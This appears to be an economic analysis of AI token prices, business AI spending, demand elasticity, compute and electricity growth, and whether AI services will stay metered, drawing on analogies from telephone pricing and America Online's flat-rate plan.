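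According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The median company in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spends $16.32. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Kharazian later said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Spending per employee in the top 1% had still risen 9% in October, so their spending may be growing more slowly rather than falling.

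Budgets are one reason spending might stay flat. Dubach imagines a bank with $2 million approved for reviewing contracts with AI. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a product that has become cheaper. The elasticity is then exactly 1, at least until the next budget. Companies that sell AI products have more reason to expand their use. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenRouter analysis, says that large enterprises tended to keep the savings, while growing companies with AI at the core of their products used more.

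Anthropic's accounts look like evidence on the other side. The filing for its planned share offering reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Some of the growth came from existing customers. Tunguz puts net revenue retention at 900%, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

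The filing covers a half-year that ended in June, before Ramp's flat months began in August, so it doesn't conflict with the spending data. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's growth was a response to falling prices, because the average price paid for tokens across the market doubled between late 2025 and May 2026, according to Silicon Data's index.

Tunguz infers an elasticity well above 1 from Anthropic's sales. When the company released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the cost of completing a task fell, and quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132%. But customers may have bought more because the new model was better. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from rivals, and we can't tell from one company's accounts.

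They do cover sales that Ramp misses. Tunguz notes that corporate-card data leaves out direct contracts with large companies and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half its revenue. Spending could therefore have kept growing in late 2026 among customers missing from Ramp's data.

### Will agents make demand more elastic?

The main argument for a higher long-run elasticity is that cheap tokens change what developers build. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune (2026) that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents. Zhang and Zhang, in a 2026 theory paper, call a related effect the "token multiplier". As Galileo Research (2026) summarises it, when prices fall, developers redesign their systems to use more tokens, as well as sending the same requests more often.

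Total use is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens used per task, so its elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of those two quantities. If prices fall tenfold and customers run three times as many tasks, the elasticity of tasks is about 0.48. Spending would fall by 70% if tokens per task stayed the same. But if developers also switch to agents that use five times as many tokens per task, that adds about 0.70 to the elasticity, for a total of about 1.18. Total use then rises 15-fold, and spending rises by half.

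Redesigning software takes months, so the day-to-day estimates from Demirer and colleagues would miss most of this effect. The effect is also limited, because developers will pay for extra tokens only if the improvement is worth more than the tokens cost. For example, five times as much reasoning would do little to improve a customer-service agent that already answers correctly.

Ramp has looked for signs that AI agents already work without people. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of weekly token use. Stevens and Kharazian (2026) report in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

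That is good evidence that autonomous agents don't yet drive demand, but it doesn't refute the token multiplier. An employee who starts an agent on a Tuesday may use a hundred times as many tokens as one who asks a chatbot a question, and all those tokens would count as weekday use.

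## Are compute and electricity use rising, and will AI stay metered?

Business spending on tokens flattened for a while in late 2026, but the companies that supply the computing kept adding capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the industry adds 100 units of computing in one quarter, it adds about 250 in the same quarter a year later. In 2023, the growth was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

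Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weak demand.

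Capital spending rose 84% in a year, while the amount of computing added grew about 150% a year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because capital spending includes buildings and ordinary servers, and Epoch AI counts chips worldwide. But they suggest that a dollar bought perhaps a third more AI computing than a year earlier.

Spending on chips and data centres has so far risen, although the investors who sold Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1 expected efficient models to reduce it. By Dubach's count, the big cloud companies, including Oracle, spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. But capital spending reflects what companies expect to sell, and they can be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter,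 which would leave them drawing on reserves or outside investors.

### Electricity

Estimates of AI's worldwide electricity use come from models that multiply the number of installed servers by the power each is assumed to draw, because no one measures the total directly. The International Energy Agency publishes the main worldwide estimate, most recently in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. For the United States, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, treats 2024 as the last historical year because its shipment data for 2025 were incomplete.

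| | Electricity use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| World, all data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh, up 17% | Estimate |
| World, AI-focused data centres, 2025 | Up 50% | Estimate |
| US, all data centres, 2024 | 192 TWh, up 14% | Estimate |
| World, all data centres, 2030 | 950 TWh | Forecast |
| US, all data centres, 2030 | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | Forecast |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Most of the electricity in these totals still goes to uses other than AI, such as websites, storage and company software, but Smith and colleagues expect AI servers alone to use 55% of the American total by 2030.

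The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, the United States would use more than two-thirds of the world's data centre electricity in 2030. The IEA's forecast for the United States, published in 2025, was about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the two American forecasts to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship. Their laboratory has also revised its estimate for 2024, which now falls at the low end of its earlier range, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than it had thought.

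Energy use per answer, by contrast, has fallen sharply. Google says in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* that the energy used by a median text prompt in its Gemini app fell 33-fold from May 2024 to May 2025, but adds that nobody has independently verified the comparison. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, according to ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy*.

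Google's total electricity use rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, to roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). That total covers the whole company, including Search, YouTube, cloud customers and model training.

Short text prompts can't account for much of such growth. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.02% of what the world's data centres use. But 0.24 watt-hours is a median, so it doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

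### Is this the Jevons paradox?

At first sight, the IEA's figures strongly support the Jevons paradox. Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. With the same number of tasks, a tenfold fall would have cut electricity use by 90%. The 50% increase therefore implies a rebound of about 156%, well above the 100% that the paradox requires.

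However, this calculation attributes the whole increase in electricity use to efficiency, and at least three other things also raised it. One is training, which used about 35% of the power drawn by American AI servers in 2024, according to the estimate Smith and colleagues use. Training budgets depend on competition between laboratories as well as on how customers respond to cheaper answers.

Electricity used for new capabilities is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer switches from asking a chatbot questions to running an agent that uses a thousand times the energy. The extra electricity is a rebound if agents worked just as well a year ago but cost too much, but not if they didn't work at any price until a better model came out. Both explanations probably apply in part to coding agents, and no published figure separates them.

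Companies also build ahead of demand, and idle servers still use power. Operators need enough servers for the busiest hour, so Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will run at only 20% of their computing capacity on average in 2030, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. On those assumptions, idling would take at least 44% of an inference server's electricity. A more efficient model would not reduce that idle use unless operators installed fewer servers. The idle power figure is based on measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory, though some industry experts thought idle servers in commercial AI data centres could draw up to 50% of their rated power. The utilisation figure comes from conversations with experts, and Smith and colleagues lacked verifiable data to check it against.

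While chips and grid connections are scarce, the Jevons paradox is also hard to test, because total electricity use depends mostly on how much equipment the industry can get. If a model needs half as much computing, another customer takes the chips it frees up. Efficiency then determines how many answers the industry produces but barely affects its power use. The paradox would be easier to test in a market with spare capacity, where companies could respond to an efficiency gain by ordering fewer chips.

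The rise in total compute and electricity use is therefore consistent with the Jevons paradox but doesn't establish that the paradox applies to AI. It is evidence against the simpler belief that more efficient models would have reduced the industry's electricity use by now.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

Chip rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. On 7 September, the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Old chips normally lose value when new ones arrive, but companies that couldn't get enough new chips were bidding for H100s. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

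The size of the increase is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rentals in mid-October with a median advertised rate of $3.53. The price also swung widely during September, so a 22% rise may reflect the choice of starting date as much as the trend.

Rents and token prices can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. The chip cost of a token is

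cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

Suppose a chip rents for $2.69 an hour and produces 5 million tokens in that time, so each million costs 54 cents. If the rent rises 22% to $3.28 but better software and a more efficient model double the output, the cost per million falls 39% to 33 cents. Newer chips can also lower the cost, and Bogaart and colleagues note that inference performance can improve much faster than the number of calculations per second.

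Average token prices also fell for reasons unrelated to chips, including a switch to cheaper models and discounts on cached text. Phillips also cites a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the IEA reports a shortage of the high-speed memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Do the prices cover the costs?

Phillips reads the divergence as a sign that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. He may be right about the industry as a whole, but the two price trends can't show it, because a seller's margin also depends on how many tokens it gets out of each chip-hour, which neither index includes.

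Company losses are better evidence of a subsidy, though they also need careful interpretation. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* cites a January 2026 report that OpenAI might lose $14 billion that year, and puts its annual revenue at about $13 billion. That loss includes the cost of research and training new models as well as the cost of answering customers. A company that sold $100 of tokens, spent $60 on serving them and spent $80 on training would lose $40, even though each token brought in more than it cost to serve.

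Whether that counts as a subsidy depends on how long the training has to go on. If the company could stop training and keep its customers, $100 would be a sustainable price. If customers leave whenever a rival has a better model, training is a running cost and today's price is too low. The second case seems closer to the market of 2026. Ramp's economist told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model appears.

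Open-weight models are the best evidence that tokens can stay cheap. A company that hosts one doesn't have to recover training costs, and more than 20 companies compete to host some of these models. Investors may be covering losses at some hosts, but so many companies are unlikely to keep selling below cost for years, yet prices for open-weight models have fallen more than fourfold a year at a given test score. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, customers could still buy the performance of earlier models at low prices.

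Customers might have to pay more for the best models. Dubach cites figures from the venture firm Menlo Ventures showing that open-weight models handle 19% of large companies' tokens but receive 4% of their spending. The average token from a closed model therefore costs these companies five to six times as much as one from an open-weight model. Some of that premium covers the higher cost of running larger models, and some is available for training. Outsiders can't tell how much goes to each, because the companies that sell closed models don't publish what each model costs to serve.

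### How companies charge now

Developers mostly pay by the token, while consumers mostly pay a monthly fee with a usage limit or pay nothing. Free use still costs money to provide, and Windows Central reports that OpenAI has put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Many business tools fall in between and sell prepaid credits, which run down faster on expensive models. Dubach describes a further step, outcome pricing, in which the customer pays for a finished piece of work and the seller bears the risk that it takes more tokens than expected.

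Coding tools went back and forth in 2025. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February with charges by the token. By June, subscribers to its $20 plan could use the agent for no extra fee. In late August Anthropic added weekly limits, saying that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and that one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models on a $200 plan. (That is the value at list prices, so Anthropic's own cost would have been lower.)

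Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, made a similar change in June 2025. It replaced the 500 fast requests a month in its $20 plan with $20 of model use at API prices. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. In the same month, GitHub began enforcing monthly allowances on its Copilot assistant and charging 4 cents for each "premium request" beyond them.

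A fixed allowance of requests worked well enough while every request was a question and an answer, but it doesn't work when one request can start an agent that runs for an hour. In 2026, DeepSeek took metering further by starting to charge twice as much at peak hours as at other times.

At a BlackRock infrastructure conference in March 2026, Sam Altman said that intelligence would be a utility like electricity or water, and that people would "buy it from us on a meter". In the same talk he said that one of the most important goals was to make it "too cheap to meter", which he called an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports his reasoning that if demand outgrows the supply of computing, AI companies will have to charge more per unit or turn some demand away. Taken literally, the two remarks conflict,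 but he may just have meant "very cheap", in which case AI could still be metered.

### When a seller can stop counting

A seller can stop charging by use if the extra use that follows costs less to serve than it would to meter and bill, and if heavy users don't crowd out everyone else.

Take the cost first. Under a flat fee, customers go on using a service until one more unit is worth nothing to them. Say that each unit costs the seller *c*, and that removing a per-unit price of *c* makes a customer use Δq more units. If the value of those units falls steadily from *c* to zero, they are worth *c*/2 on average, so the waste is

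L = ½ · c · Δq

Dropping the meter makes sense when L is smaller than the cost of metering. Counting tokens is nearly free, since software does it anyway. The main costs of metering are disputes, unexpected bills and customers who hesitate before every question because they pay for each one.

The table applies this to three customers who each double their use when metering ends. It uses list prices as the seller's costs, which overstates the waste wherever there is a markup. A chat has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The agent in the second row calls its model 50 times per task, with 40,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call.

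| A month of use | Model | Metered bill | Waste if use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 short chats | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.54 | $0.27 |
| 200 agent tasks | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $66 | $33 |
| 200 agent tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

The last row uses Dubach's figure of $10 per benchmark task for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and everyday tasks may well be easier. At low effort the model used about a tenth as many output tokens. Caching would also lower the bill for the agent in the second row, to about $23 if DeepSeek charged a tenth of the normal rate for 80% of the input.

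For the chat user, a meter would save 27 cents a month, which hardly justifies the effort of metering. Short chats on a small model are already too cheap to meter in Strauss's sense, and companies do give them away. Agents are not yet that cheap, since an employer would notice the $2,000 bill and a seller who charged a flat $20 for the same work would take a noticeable loss.

Cheaper electricity would do little to change this. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts at full load. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 15 cents an hour, under 5% of the September rent. The rest pays for the chip, the building, the staff and the owner's profit. Critics of Strauss's forecast made the same point about nuclear fuel.

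Crowding depends on the time of day. An extra request at 3 a.m. may use a server that would otherwise be idle, while the same request at the busiest hour delays someone else or forces the seller to buy another chip. So a seller could keep a flat fee and restrict only the heaviest users at peak times, or let agents run without limit overnight.

Telephone companies used a similar mix of flat and metered pricing for much of the 20th century. Most American households paid a flat monthly fee for local calls but paid by the minute for long-distance calls, which used scarcer lines. Unlimited national calling also became normal once capacity was plentiful.

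Switching from metered to flat pricing can go badly if the provider doesn't have enough capacity. In December 1996 America Online, then the largest American internet provider, replaced hourly charges with unlimited access for $19.95 a month. Members stayed connected longer, each tying up a modem, and others got a busy signal when they dialled in. After state attorneys general complained, the company agreed to refunds. It kept the flat fee and bought more modems.

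That remedy worked partly because demand had a ceiling. A household with one telephone line could occupy one modem for at most 24 hours a day, and in practice for less because people sleep. A customer with a flat-rate AI plan can leave a hundred agents running overnight.
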